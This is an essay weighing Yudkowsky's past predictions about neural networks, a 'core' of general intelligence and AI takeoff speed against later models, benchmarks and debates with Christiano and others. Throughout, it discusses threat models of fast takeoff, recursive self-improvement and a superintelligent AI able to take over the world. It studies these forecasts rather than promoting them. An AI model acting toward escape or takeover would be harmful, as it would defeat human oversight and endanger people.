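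One listener thought he had given in too easily. This listener argued that a system trained only to imitate text will get ever closer to mimicking general intelligence without reaching it, because imitation alone can't produce anything new. Another listener replied with an argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a model that predicted text well enough to match the best human in every specialty could combine those abilities and surpass any of the people who wrote the text. Even if the first listener is right, the objection applies only to models that learn only by imitation, and developers have since added other kinds of training.

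### Whether the error was only about timing

Later in 2023, Gwern gave a milder account of the mistake, saying that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. Yudkowsky had mainly objected that nobody can see what they are doing inside, which makes them extremely hard to trust with human-level power. Gwern thought Yudkowsky had been wrong about the timing, as had Gwern himself and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject. He recalled how unimpressive networks were in 2008, when even Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their most enthusiastic promoters, had nothing better to show than wins in handwritten-digit recognition contests. Gwern made an exception only for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Legg based his forecast partly on the growth of computing power and partly on discoveries in neuroscience that leading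 AI systems have mostly done without.

A reader replied that more evidence had been available at the time. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Geoffrey Hinton presented a network that compressed pictures of handwritten characters into a few dozen units and learned to reconstruct them. Because the network needed no labels, Hinton could train it on a great deal of data. Language models also learn from unlabeled data, so one ingredient of their success had already been demonstrated before Yudkowsky wrote his 2008 remarks on neural networks.

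A harsher critic, who had long favored neural networks, rejected the whole defense, arguing that if no other approach ever had a chance, it does little to help Yudkowsky's case that he merely thought other approaches would be safer. The critic blamed groupthink and suspected that some people still took their beliefs about AI from old blog posts rather than from the research. Another commenter cited the Fridman interview as proof that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks would not work. Gwern asked which neural networks the commenter meant, since there have been several kinds. On Gwern's reading of the transcript, Yudkowsky had doubted that deep learning would get from early successes like AlphaGo to general AI.

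That answer gives the critics much of what they wanted, because doubting that deep learning will lead to general AI is a doubt about how far the method can go, not about when. Gwern's account fits the 2008 posts, in which Yudkowsky was unenthusiastic about neural networks but did not predict that they would fail. It fits the Fridman interview less well, because Yudkowsky's complaint there was not that GPT-4 had come early. The difference matters in practice because people who are wrong only about the date can keep their research plan and work faster, while people who are wrong about the method may have been planning for an AI that nobody was going to build.

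### "On the threshold"

Fridman also asked whether Yudkowsky would know a general intelligence when he saw one. Yudkowsky compared the situation to slowly boiling a frog and said borderline cases are always hard to judge. Some people saw a spark of general intelligence in GPT-4, while others thought general AI was fifty years away. Fridman wondered whether a phase shift might still come, after which nobody could doubt that an AI was generally intelligent.

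Yudkowsky said he had expected a series of distinct discoveries. Transformers would be one, people would stack them up, and then a final discovery would produce something more clearly general. Instead, OpenAI had built GPT-4 with what he guessed was basically the architecture of GPT-3 and perhaps twenty times as much computing power. He described the result as "on the threshold and neither here nor there", and called it maybe just barely a general intelligence, or a narrow general intelligence, or something people lacked the words for. He said twice that this was not quite how he had expected things to play out.

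Yudkowsky was talking about how sharply the arrival of general AI would stand out, and he did not mention how long AI would then take to become vastly superhuman. A listener therefore went a step too far in taking his remark as a clear sign that recent progress looked more like a slow takeoff to him than he had expected. However, a less distinct arrival does make it less likely that earlier systems would give little warning, which is one part of the fast-takeoff story.

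### What a sharp core predicts

The admission about the threshold bears directly on the idea of a core of general intelligence. The fullest defense of a sharp core is Thane Ruthenis's essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which argues that a system either has general intelligence or does not. Ruthenis wrote it to explain a pessimism shared with Yudkowsky and Soares, but warned that Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with some of the framing.

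Ruthenis supports this by comparing intelligence to Turing-completeness and probability theory. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation. The bar is fairly low, but a system that falls just short of it is much less capable. A few simple requirements on good reasoning uniquely determine the rules of probability, and anyone who breaks those rules reasons badly. The comparisons show that some valuable abilities are all-or-nothing and that there may be only one way to have them, but not that intelligence is one of these abilities.

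Ruthenis argues that an agent must be able to model anything if it is to succeed anywhere, because the world has levels that follow different rules and nobody knows in advance what the next level will be like. A ball, for example, follows different rules from the particles that compose it, and a market follows different rules from a single trader. But the step from succeeding anywhere to modeling anything is weak, because an agent that could model most of what it encountered would also do well, and that ability comes in degrees.

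Yudkowsky had a similar picture when he talked to Ngo in 2021. He described science as many shallow and medium steps with an occasional very deep one, and said that it works only if all the pieces are available. Suppose a mind has ten parts, x₁ to x₁₀, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if missing. A sharp core corresponds to usefulness being the product x₁·x₂·…·x₁₀, which stays at 0 with nine parts and jumps to 1 with the tenth. If usefulness were instead the average of the parts, nine of them would already give nine-tenths of the benefit. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky made the same point about the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their Flyer, but not "prototypes that flew but 80% slower".

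Yudkowsky told Ngo that before AGI, people would build profitable industries that were "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does". But he thought pre-AGI systems would not manage anything that required many different new abilities at once. GPT-4 was awkward for this view because it was moderately good at a great many things. A listener to his April 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel wrote that Yudkowsky had believed intelligence would not function without the full core, and that GPT-4 had falsified this. The listener advised treating this summary with some skepticism, and it does overstate what Yudkowsky had told Ngo.

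### No core, an incomplete core or a weak core

The simplest explanation of GPT-4's partial success is that there is no core. Quintin Pope argues along these lines in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, describing progress since GPT-3 as "fast, but smooth". He also discusses Yudkowsky's own remark that people are not fully general, since otherwise they would be as good at programming as at the tasks evolution shaped them for. In 2021, Ngo had doubted that human minds run on very different algorithms from chimpanzee minds, because the brains are so similar. He attributed much of the human leap to a sudden growth of culture, which has no counterpart in AI training. If there is no core, models should keep improving steadily and be best at whatever their training covers, and further training should fix any particular weakness before long.

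Alternatively, the core exists and GPT-4 did not have all of it, but the parts, or shallow substitutes for them, proved useful on their own. Ruthenis illustrates how this could work with a prompt that defines the nonsense word "vulpnftj" as −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. A language model answers 2. It has surely never seen the word used as a variable, so it must have learned something from the prompt, but Ruthenis thinks it only fills in a blank in a procedure built during training. On this account, the procedure for learning a variable's name sits below one for solving equations, which sits below one for mathematical reasoning in general. There are other procedures for philosophy or literary analysis. Together they cover nearly every abstraction people have written about, but the model cannot build new ones once its training is over.

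If language models have an incomplete core, this weakness should survive a great deal of scaling and then vanish abruptly when somebody supplies the missing part. On this view, the usefulness of language models is also a reason to expect a faster takeoff. Ruthenis argues that if models can do this much without general intelligence, the first system to acquire it will already have far more computing power and training than it needs, and could become strongly superintelligent within a few steps of a single training run.

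GPT-4 might also have had the whole core in a weak form. Ruthenis allows for this too, noting that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. The core might receive little of a model's computing power, or learned habits might override it most of the time. Such a model would show general reasoning, but unreliably, and would improve as the core gained computing power or influence. Ruthenis worries that researchers could examine a weak core without noticing it. Their experiments would mostly teach them about the habits, and what they learned would no longer apply once the core became dominant.

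Yudkowsky's phrases do not make clear which of these he believed. "Just barely a general intelligence" suggests a weak core, while "narrow general intelligence" could equally mean an incomplete one. The difference affects the forecast. In *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, Ruthenis puts language models on a continuous path to superintelligence if they are already general. If they are not, but the same approach can produce general models, there will be a discontinuity. If it cannot, the question is whether language models can automate AI research within that approach. Ruthenis treats the time needed to find a better approach as a mostly separate matter.

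### Reasoning models and agents

GPT-4 alone was not enough evidence to decide between these explanations, but later models made them harder to defend. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers. Agents are models that use tools, such as a programming environment, over many steps with little supervision. In 2021 Yudkowsky had complained that GPT-3 could not use more computing power on a single problem. Reasoning models can, because a longer chain uses more computing power and often gives a better answer.

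This change was smaller than the final discovery he had pictured, but it involved more than adding layers. The claim that stacking layers alone will not reach general AI has therefore never been cleanly tested beyond GPT-4. Both he and his critics have a fair point, since developers found they needed something else but could easily add it to the method he had doubted.

In *A Bear Case*, written before GPT-5 came out, Ruthenis made definite forecasts based on the incomplete-core view. He predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps" but no fundamental change. He also expected that training in reasoning would not carry over much to fields where answers are hard to check.

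The forecast that improvements would be subtle has held up poorly. Transformer reported in 2026, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, that language models carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. Steven Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff from a different kind of AI, agreed in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* that coding agents seemed an important development. His interviewer, who had programmed since the age of ten, said he no longer really looked at his code. The forecast about hard-to-check fields is more difficult to judge. Computers can test programs and check formal proofs, so even enormous gains in programming and mathematics would not contradict it.

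Ngo had found a better test in 2021. Yudkowsky held that even a person of low intelligence has the core of general intelligence and a chimpanzee does not. Ngo asked whether an AI without much general intelligence could still beat such a person at science. Yudkowsky said he had not thought much about the question, but suspected that such systems could not reach that person's level. Ngo called this a strong prediction. Agents that do skilled technical work unaided for long stretches are now well above that level, at least in the parts of science that consist of calculation and programming. Either training can produce more ability without the core than Yudkowsky suspected, or these models have acquired some of the core.

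He had already prepared the second answer in the same conversation, when he asked himself whether people might somehow use shallow systems to produce correct science papers within five years. He replied by asking whether such a system would not have "shallowly learned stuff that adds up to deep stuff". This position is coherent and close to the weak-core explanation, but it also protects the idea of a core from most evidence, because it can explain both failures and successes by whether the core has formed. He did name one result that would surprise him: a skillful scientist that thinks ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute and no deep ones. However, there is no agreed way to tell deep thoughts from shallow ones inside a model.

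The best current evidence for a missing part comes from Patel (2026), who expects rapid progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he forecasts superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because models lack basic learning abilities and this limits their productivity. Ruthenis described a very similar weakness. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) hosted, the economist Ege Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and have robots fold laundry at roughly human speed. People learn unfamiliar games and household chores without much trouble, yet these AI abilities were still forecasts in late 2026.

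Those who doubt the core can answer that training covers such tasks poorly. If models pick them up over the next year or two through ordinary improvement, that answer will look right. A sudden gain would not prove them wrong, because on long tasks a modest gain in reliability can look like a new ability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, finishes a task of 100 independent steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time.

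The evidence so far contradicts the strong version of the incomplete core, in which the parts are of little use until the last one arrives. The version in which the parts are useful but learning is missing remains possible, and it predicts what Patel observed. A weak core and no core are hard to tell apart, since both imply steady improvement from here. The view that there is no core has needed the fewest revisions since 2021, but it does not yet explain why models that do so much expert work learn so poorly on the job.

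### Where Yudkowsky now thinks scaling stops

Yudkowsky told Fridman that he was trying not to be wrong in the same way as before, and that if this was how things were scaling, GPT-5 might be "more unambiguously a general intelligence". He did not offer a new limit to replace his old one. He worried that turning back would become even harder once companies had built such a model into the economy. Less than two years earlier, his answer about a GPT-5 writing correct science papers had been largely "nope". The two remarks concern different achievements, but he was clearly no longer confident that he knew the limits of the method. He offered his new guess only as a possibility, and Patel's argument over GPT-6 suggests that the boundary was still unclear more than three years later.

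Yudkowsky's later statements leave the question just as open. He and Soares published answers to readers' questions alongside their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the question *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* with "It isn't clear". They recall that people used to say large language models (LLMs) could think only in a single pass, until researchers got them to produce long chains of reasoning and then review and extend them. They add that other approaches may reach superintelligence soon even if language models do not, and that they wrote the book to warn about superintelligence rather than about language models in particular.

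Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious about dates in *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote. They would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Their forecast does not depend on any particular AI design. They still hold that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence.

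His stated view on scaling did change, from denying that the method would reach general AI to not knowing whether it will. "It isn't clear" is an honest answer, but it can't be tested against future models. Other people with similar fears still take a side. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disagrees with those who see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence, who he says are probably more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance.

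Whether the method has a limit may also matter less than the old argument assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that if scaling ever stalls, the leading laboratories will spend a few months trying new approaches they already have, and scaling will then continue from where it stopped. If so, Yudkowsky could have been right that general AI needs a further insight but wrong to expect that need to delay it for long.

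## How long AI stays near human level

Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would cross the human range quickly goes back to a diagram he used in lectures and described in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that in everyday life people think of intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to the right. He put the village idiot and Einstein almost together because the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. Einstein had at most minor genetic differences, or "engine tweaks".

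When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end of the line for things like a planet-sized computer. A reader of the essay pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the list of shared parts would put the mouse next to Einstein too.

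The essay makes no forecast about timing, but readers inferred one, which Scott Alexander spelled out in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). The gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial next to the immense gap between mice and chimpanzees, whether measured by neurons, differences in brain structure or the work evolution had to do. An AI that took decades to reach the average person's level might therefore reach Einstein's in the same year.

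### The arithmetic of a quick crossing

To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose the distance from a chimpanzee to the weakest human performer is 10 units, and the distance from there to the best human is 1 unit. If AI takes ten years to cover the first distance, it crosses the human range in one year at the same speed. If it also improves itself and is moving ten times as fast by then, it needs about five weeks.

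The calculation assumes that ability is a single quantity, so a system that overtakes the village idiot does so at everything. It also assumes that progress is steady or accelerating, although budgets, computers and methods all change over a decade. Finally, it assumes that nothing holds AI near the level of its training data. A language model may rise quickly to roughly that level and then need some other source of improvement. If progress then fell to a fifth of its earlier speed, crossing the human range would take five years, even if that range were as narrow as Yudkowsky drew it.

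Yudkowsky measured how much brains differ in design. Using that measure in a forecast also assumes that it indicates how much work it takes to get from one level of performance to another. A chess beginner and a grandmaster have nearly the same kind of brain, and most of the difference between them comes from years of practice. Similar designs are therefore weak evidence that levels of performance are close.

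One LessWrong reader applied Yudkowsky's intelligence scale to real models, treating GPT-2 as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as somewhat above the village idiot. Those models came out about four years apart. If the gap from chimpanzee to village idiot is ten times the gap from village idiot to Einstein, an Einstein-level model should have followed GPT-4 in about five months. The reader thought this was very unlikely to happen even within a year, and doubted that Yudkowsky believed it would.

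### What he told Patel

In April 2023, soon after telling Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected, Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether the steady improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 inclined him towards a slower or more incremental takeoff. Yudkowsky said he now thought it "a bit more" likely that AI would stay around human level for a while, with strange results. He said GPT-4 was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had been visualizing.

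He was presumably referring to the whole series of language models, since GPT-4 was only weeks old. The models had grown more capable for several years and were still neither clearly below nor clearly above human level.

He attributed his error to not having thought enough about the stage when an AI has only some capabilities. Capabilities always arrive in some order, but he had found it much easier to picture the endpoint, where an AI has all of them. In retrospect, he considered this a somewhat predictable mistake.

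The diagnosis drops the assumption that ability is a single quantity, which can greatly change the forecast. Suppose AI takes one year to go from the level of a weak human to beyond the best human at each of ten skills. If it starts on all ten together, it passes through the human range in a year. If it starts on a new skill every two years, it takes 19 years, even though it masters each skill as quickly as the old picture suggests. For most of that time, it is better than people at some skills and worse at others.

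Patel then asked how much Yudkowsky's model of intelligence had changed, and he answered "Very little." This is hard to accept as it stands, because the line from mouse to Einstein was itself a model of intelligence, and if abilities arrive separately over many years, a system has no single place on it. A forecaster can misjudge the order in which abilities arrive without being wrong about what intelligence is, but to defend his answer that way, Yudkowsky would have to hold that the line describes finished minds and was never a good guide to systems still gaining abilities.

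When Patel asked how long systems would remain at about human level before FOOM or something else drastic, he shrugged and offered no new estimate to replace the old one. He did say the period would end when AIs became better than people at building AI systems. FOOM would definitely be visible at that point, he said, and it might start earlier.

### The concession of 2025

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart with the tiny gap was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject, probably his wager with Christiano on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also said that the crossing had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history,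 and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

Several LessWrong readers could not see what Yudkowsky was conceding. They had always taken the diagram to be about the vast space above Einstein, and language models had provided no evidence about that. A critic who had called the diagram the most obvious example of a mistake by Yudkowsky and his colleagues accepted this objection and apologized for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told the critic there was nothing to take back, because he had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

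This goes further than his remarks in the Patel interview about what he had been visualizing, because here he accepts that he had an expectation about time and that it was wrong. It also clarifies how the diagram's author now understands it.

His percentage is a weaker defense than it looks, because computers had a tiny fraction of today's power for most of the period it covers. Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years, which leaves about seventy for everything before. That ratio, roughly fourteen to one, is more lopsided than the ten to one in the example above, so the picture seems to survive in relative terms. But the time researchers spent waiting for better machines is weak evidence of how far apart a mouse and a person are. The crossing was also unfinished when he wrote.

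Another reader argued that even if AI took another ten years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, the rise would still look almost vertical on a long enough graph. Others replied by quoting Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of "fast" as weeks or hours. A commenter who had once worked at MIRI remembered the claim as being that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The commenter thought that many forecasts by people around MIRI at the time depended on this stronger version.

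In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier wrote that Yudkowsky had once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the village idiot and Einstein, but that there had in fact been "plenty of time in the intermediate zone". She used this as evidence against a fast takeoff. According to Collier, Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay by saying that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. He was disputing the importance of her point, having already granted the point itself on Twitter.

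### Whether the training method explains the delay

Yudkowsky could still be right that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is short for minds in general, if something peculiar to language models slowed them down. One LessWrong commenter argued that these models quickly reached roughly human ability because they learned to imitate people, and that imitation then became less helpful. Developers can collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, but they have no comparable supply of text that shows how the best minds think.

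An opponent replied that progress had not slowed near human level. The length of tasks that models could complete had kept growing smoothly, and if anything faster after GPT-4. The commenter answered that this was the wrong comparison. Within a single training run, a model goes from random numbers to something like human ability in months, whereas each later advance requires new research by people. In the old FOOM scenario, a single process went from nothing, through human level, to superintelligence.

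Both of them may be right, since they were timing different things. Capability rises as steeply during training as Yudkowsky imagined, and it stops near human level. But this defense makes his view a claim about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, so no language model can be evidence for or against it.

Another commenter blamed the balance between knowledge and intelligence. Language models need far more examples than a person does to learn something, and they make up for it by knowing an enormous amount. If extra knowledge raises performance less than extra intelligence would, models that improve mainly by gaining knowledge will cross the human range slowly. Someone objected that researchers had hardly tried to make game-playing programs learn from few examples, because the programs could easily generate more games by playing against themselves. The slow learning might therefore reflect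 developers' priorities rather than a limit of the method.

### Crossing times in games

Games offer longer records, and their players have ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating. A beginner's Elo rating, which rises and falls with results, is about 800, and the highest any person had reached was 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, may have played at about 800. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above every human rating. The estimate for 1957 comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but an error of several years would not change the conclusion.

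Grace (2020) estimated in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that AI took more than thirty years to cross that range, ending with AlphaGo in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years for checkers, from around 1956 to 1994.

| Game | First program to beginner level | Beginner to superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years |
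| Checkers | about 4 years | about 38 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years |

In these games, AI took longer to cross the human range than to reach the bottom of it, the opposite of what the old view predicts. This pattern does not hold for every task. On ImageNet, a large test of recognizing what is in a photograph, computers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years (AI Impacts, 2020).

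Grace's figures changed Alexander's mind. He had found Yudkowsky's argument really convincing and had used the sudden success of Go programs to support it in an introduction to superintelligence. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he reported that Grace had taken a broader view and found the opposite, and he called her evidence very convincing overall. Go programs did leap past the professionals within about six months, but they had been playing at the level of strong amateurs since about 2011, so the leap started from a higher level than it seemed.

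The comparison has a flaw that favors the critics. It equates a Go beginner, who has hardly played, with the village idiot in Yudkowsky's picture, who has less natural ability. One commenter guessed that an average person could become a fairly strong amateur with enough practice. The gap between an unusually untalented person and the best player, both fully trained, might then be about ten stones, where a stone is one extra move the weaker player gets at the start. The commenter also estimated that doubling the size of a network like AlphaZero's was worth about one stone, so a ten-stone gain would require a network about a thousand times larger.

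These are rough guesses, but they show how much the answer depends on which people are compared. Yudkowsky usually had talent in mind, as when he told Ngo what a 10th-percentile adult could learn to do if somebody paid them well. The range of talent may be much narrower than the range from novice to champion, and a thousandfold increase in size need not take decades if a company will pay for it. But employers hire people who are already trained, so the wider range is what matters for when AI can replace those workers.

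### Uneven systems

The AI systems of late 2026 are a much harder test for the single line than GPT-4 was. Alexander once illustrated a hard takeoff with a hypothetical AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it has not started building a ring around the sun.

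Models of the same generation still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

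Kelly and colleagues looked for failures, so these scores do not show how often models fail at ordinary visual tasks. They built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts, and they kept only those where a wrong answer would seem absurd. Still, the best models could nearly always answer some version of a question correctly, so their main weakness was unreliability.

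Other tests from the same months also point to perception as the weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at visual puzzles by cause. Misperceiving the picture caused 53% of them, failing to infer something the picture only implied caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused just 5%. When five or more models failed a puzzle, most of them usually failed for the same reason, which suggests a weakness in the general method more than in any one company's product.

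Even within vision, a model's level varies from one ability to another. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 perceptual abilities, but it trailed a Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 Max, at perceiving color. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the test, all eight models had failed on 61.8% of the counting questions. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgment, GPT-6 Astra beat the human participants in every category of question about real photographs. It correctly judged whether objects lay within a certain distance 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. On simulated scenes, people did better than all the models that had no special training for the test. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the exact margins are uncertain.

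### Whether the period has a length

For one skill, "time in the near-human range" starts when AI passes a weak human performer and ends when it passes the best. It is harder to define for a whole profile of skills. If we counted from when AI enters the range on its first skill to when it leaves the range on its last, AI would have entered by 1957, with chess, and been there for almost seventy years, which is not what anybody in this dispute means.

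Counting only general-purpose language models is more sensible, but it leaves the starting date open. By Yudkowsky's description to Patel, GPT-4 was near human level in 2023, but by his later remark, AI did not reach even the village idiot's level until 2024. At the end of 2026, the period has therefore lasted between two and four years, or six if GPT-3 counts, and in some skills it has not ended. Averaging over skills would give a definite answer, but that answer would depend on the weight given to each skill, such as counting coffee mugs or proving theorems.

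The answer is clearer for individual fields. AI surpassed the best humans at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017. At judging distances from photographs, it has surpassed the typical participant in a study, but not necessarily the best human. Mathematics is the most important case. In 2020 GPT-3 still got some three-digit additions wrong, and six years later AI had proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. AI now surpasses the best humans at finding proofs for precisely stated problems. But mathematicians also decide which problems are worth posing and invent the concepts needed to state them, and proving an old conjecture doesn't test those abilities.

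In 2025 a LessWrong commenter defending Yudkowsky pointed out that the best available model had barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter suggested that the diagram would have aged very well if AI reached Einstein's level within another couple of years. That is roughly what happened in theorem proving. Crossing the human range took two to six years, depending on where one starts counting, compared with 49 in chess. Collier's criticism of the diagram was fair when she wrote it but is less fair now, at least in this field. Yudkowsky was still right to concede the point about time, because even two years is far longer than the weeks or hours discussed in 2008.

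His theory of takeoff also gives AI research more weight than any other skill, because of the feedback loop. A model could pass human level in AI research while still miscounting mugs. Its weaknesses would delay the loop only if AI research depends on the abilities it lacks, and an inability to learn on the job, which Patel considers the main shortcoming, is more likely to cause a delay than poor eyesight.

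## Faster and smoother than predicted at the same time

Language models became good at mathematics and programming earlier than most forecasters had expected, but they took years to pass through the human range, which Yudkowsky had expected them to cross quickly. Someone could call this progress fast because it came early or slow because it was gradual. The takeoff debate is about how gradual progress is, but people often cite evidence about how early it came.

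### Date and abruptness

A logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, keeps the two apart. Let A(t) be how far AI has come by time t, from 0 for very weak to 1 for vastly superhuman, with

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/w)).

The midpoint t₀ is the date when A(t) reaches 50%. The width w, in years, sets how abrupt the rise is. A(t) reaches 10% at t₀ − w·ln 9 and 90% at t₀ + w·ln 9, so that rise takes 2w·ln 9, or about 4.4w. The table compares a late, abrupt course with an early, smooth one.

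| | Late and abrupt | Early and smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint t₀ | 2045 | 2030 |
| Width w | 0.1 years | 2 years |
| Reaches 10% | October 2044 | August 2025 |
| Reaches 90% | March 2045 | May 2034 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | about 5 months | about 9 years |
| Steepest gain | 21 points a month | 1 point a month |
| Level at the start of 2027 | practically 0 | 18% |

The numbers are only illustrations, and neither column is a forecast that Yudkowsky made. Someone who expected the late, abrupt course but got the early, smooth one could correctly say at the start of 2027 that AI was far ahead of their expectations and also improving much more gradually than they had pictured. They would have had the midpoint wrong by 15 years and the width wrong by a factor of 20, and correcting one error would not correct the other.

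The date AI arrives may still indirectly affect how abrupt the takeoff is. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon than if it arrives late. One possible reason is that by 2045 the world may already have enough computers to run the right method at enormous scale the same week it is found, whereas in 2030 somebody might have to build them first.

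### Why a slow takeoff means more AI sooner

*Takeoff speeds* (Paul Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case for a smooth course. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world. If a project can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it should have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much to train one that could merely transform it.

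Christiano concluded that the two sides mainly disagree about what happens before superintelligence. On the slow view, AI affects the world sooner and more strongly. He proposed a test based on world output, the total value of everything the world produces. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, which is unprecedented, and doubling in one year would take 100%.

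Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff means faster progress. The claim relies on comparing both scenarios by counting back from the date of superintelligence, but he pointed out that this date depends on how AI works. He thought a correct graph would show the slow line starting to climb a little before the fast line peaks, and reaching the top later.

Christiano and Yudkowsky are each right about a different comparison of logistic curves. If a smooth course and an abrupt one both have their midpoint in 2045, then in 2040 the smooth one is at 8% and the abrupt one is still practically at zero, as Christiano says. If both reach 10% on the same day, the abrupt one is ahead from then on, as Yudkowsky says. Christiano's slogan is therefore true only if the date of superintelligence is held fixed, so it can't be used to predict that date.

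Yudkowsky also disliked the test itself. He predicted that no four-year doubling would come first, but partly because of law and bureaucracy. He expected regulators to keep AI out of housing, medicine and transport until it was strong enough to go around them, so growth would stay near 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead". Christiano answered that factories, chips, solar panels and data centers leave plenty of room for growth. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, a takeoff could fail Christiano's test even though AI's abilities had risen quite smoothly, because the test measures how abruptly the economy changes, which is only indirect evidence of how abruptly AI improves.

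In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a slow takeoff in this sense a 69% chance, down about four points after the debate between the two men. Christiano was about as confident as they were, putting a fast takeoff by his own definition at about 30% and the more extreme kind Yudkowsky imagined at perhaps 10 to 20%.

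### The debate of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay in an online chat, and the two then argued about it directly. They continued a week later with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress.

Yudkowsky's main example of an abrupt change was the step from chimpanzees to humans. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Alexander calculated that if 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years this step took correspond to about one year, which would be too short for a four-year doubling.

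Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. But AI companies work directly on making AI useful and will make any easy improvement as soon as they can. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when somebody notices, but few companies that care about profit make this mistake. Yudkowsky granted that this might change the curve. He thought the human case still proved that a small change in design can open up a wide range of abilities at once, and that Christiano had only given reasons why AI might not go the same way.

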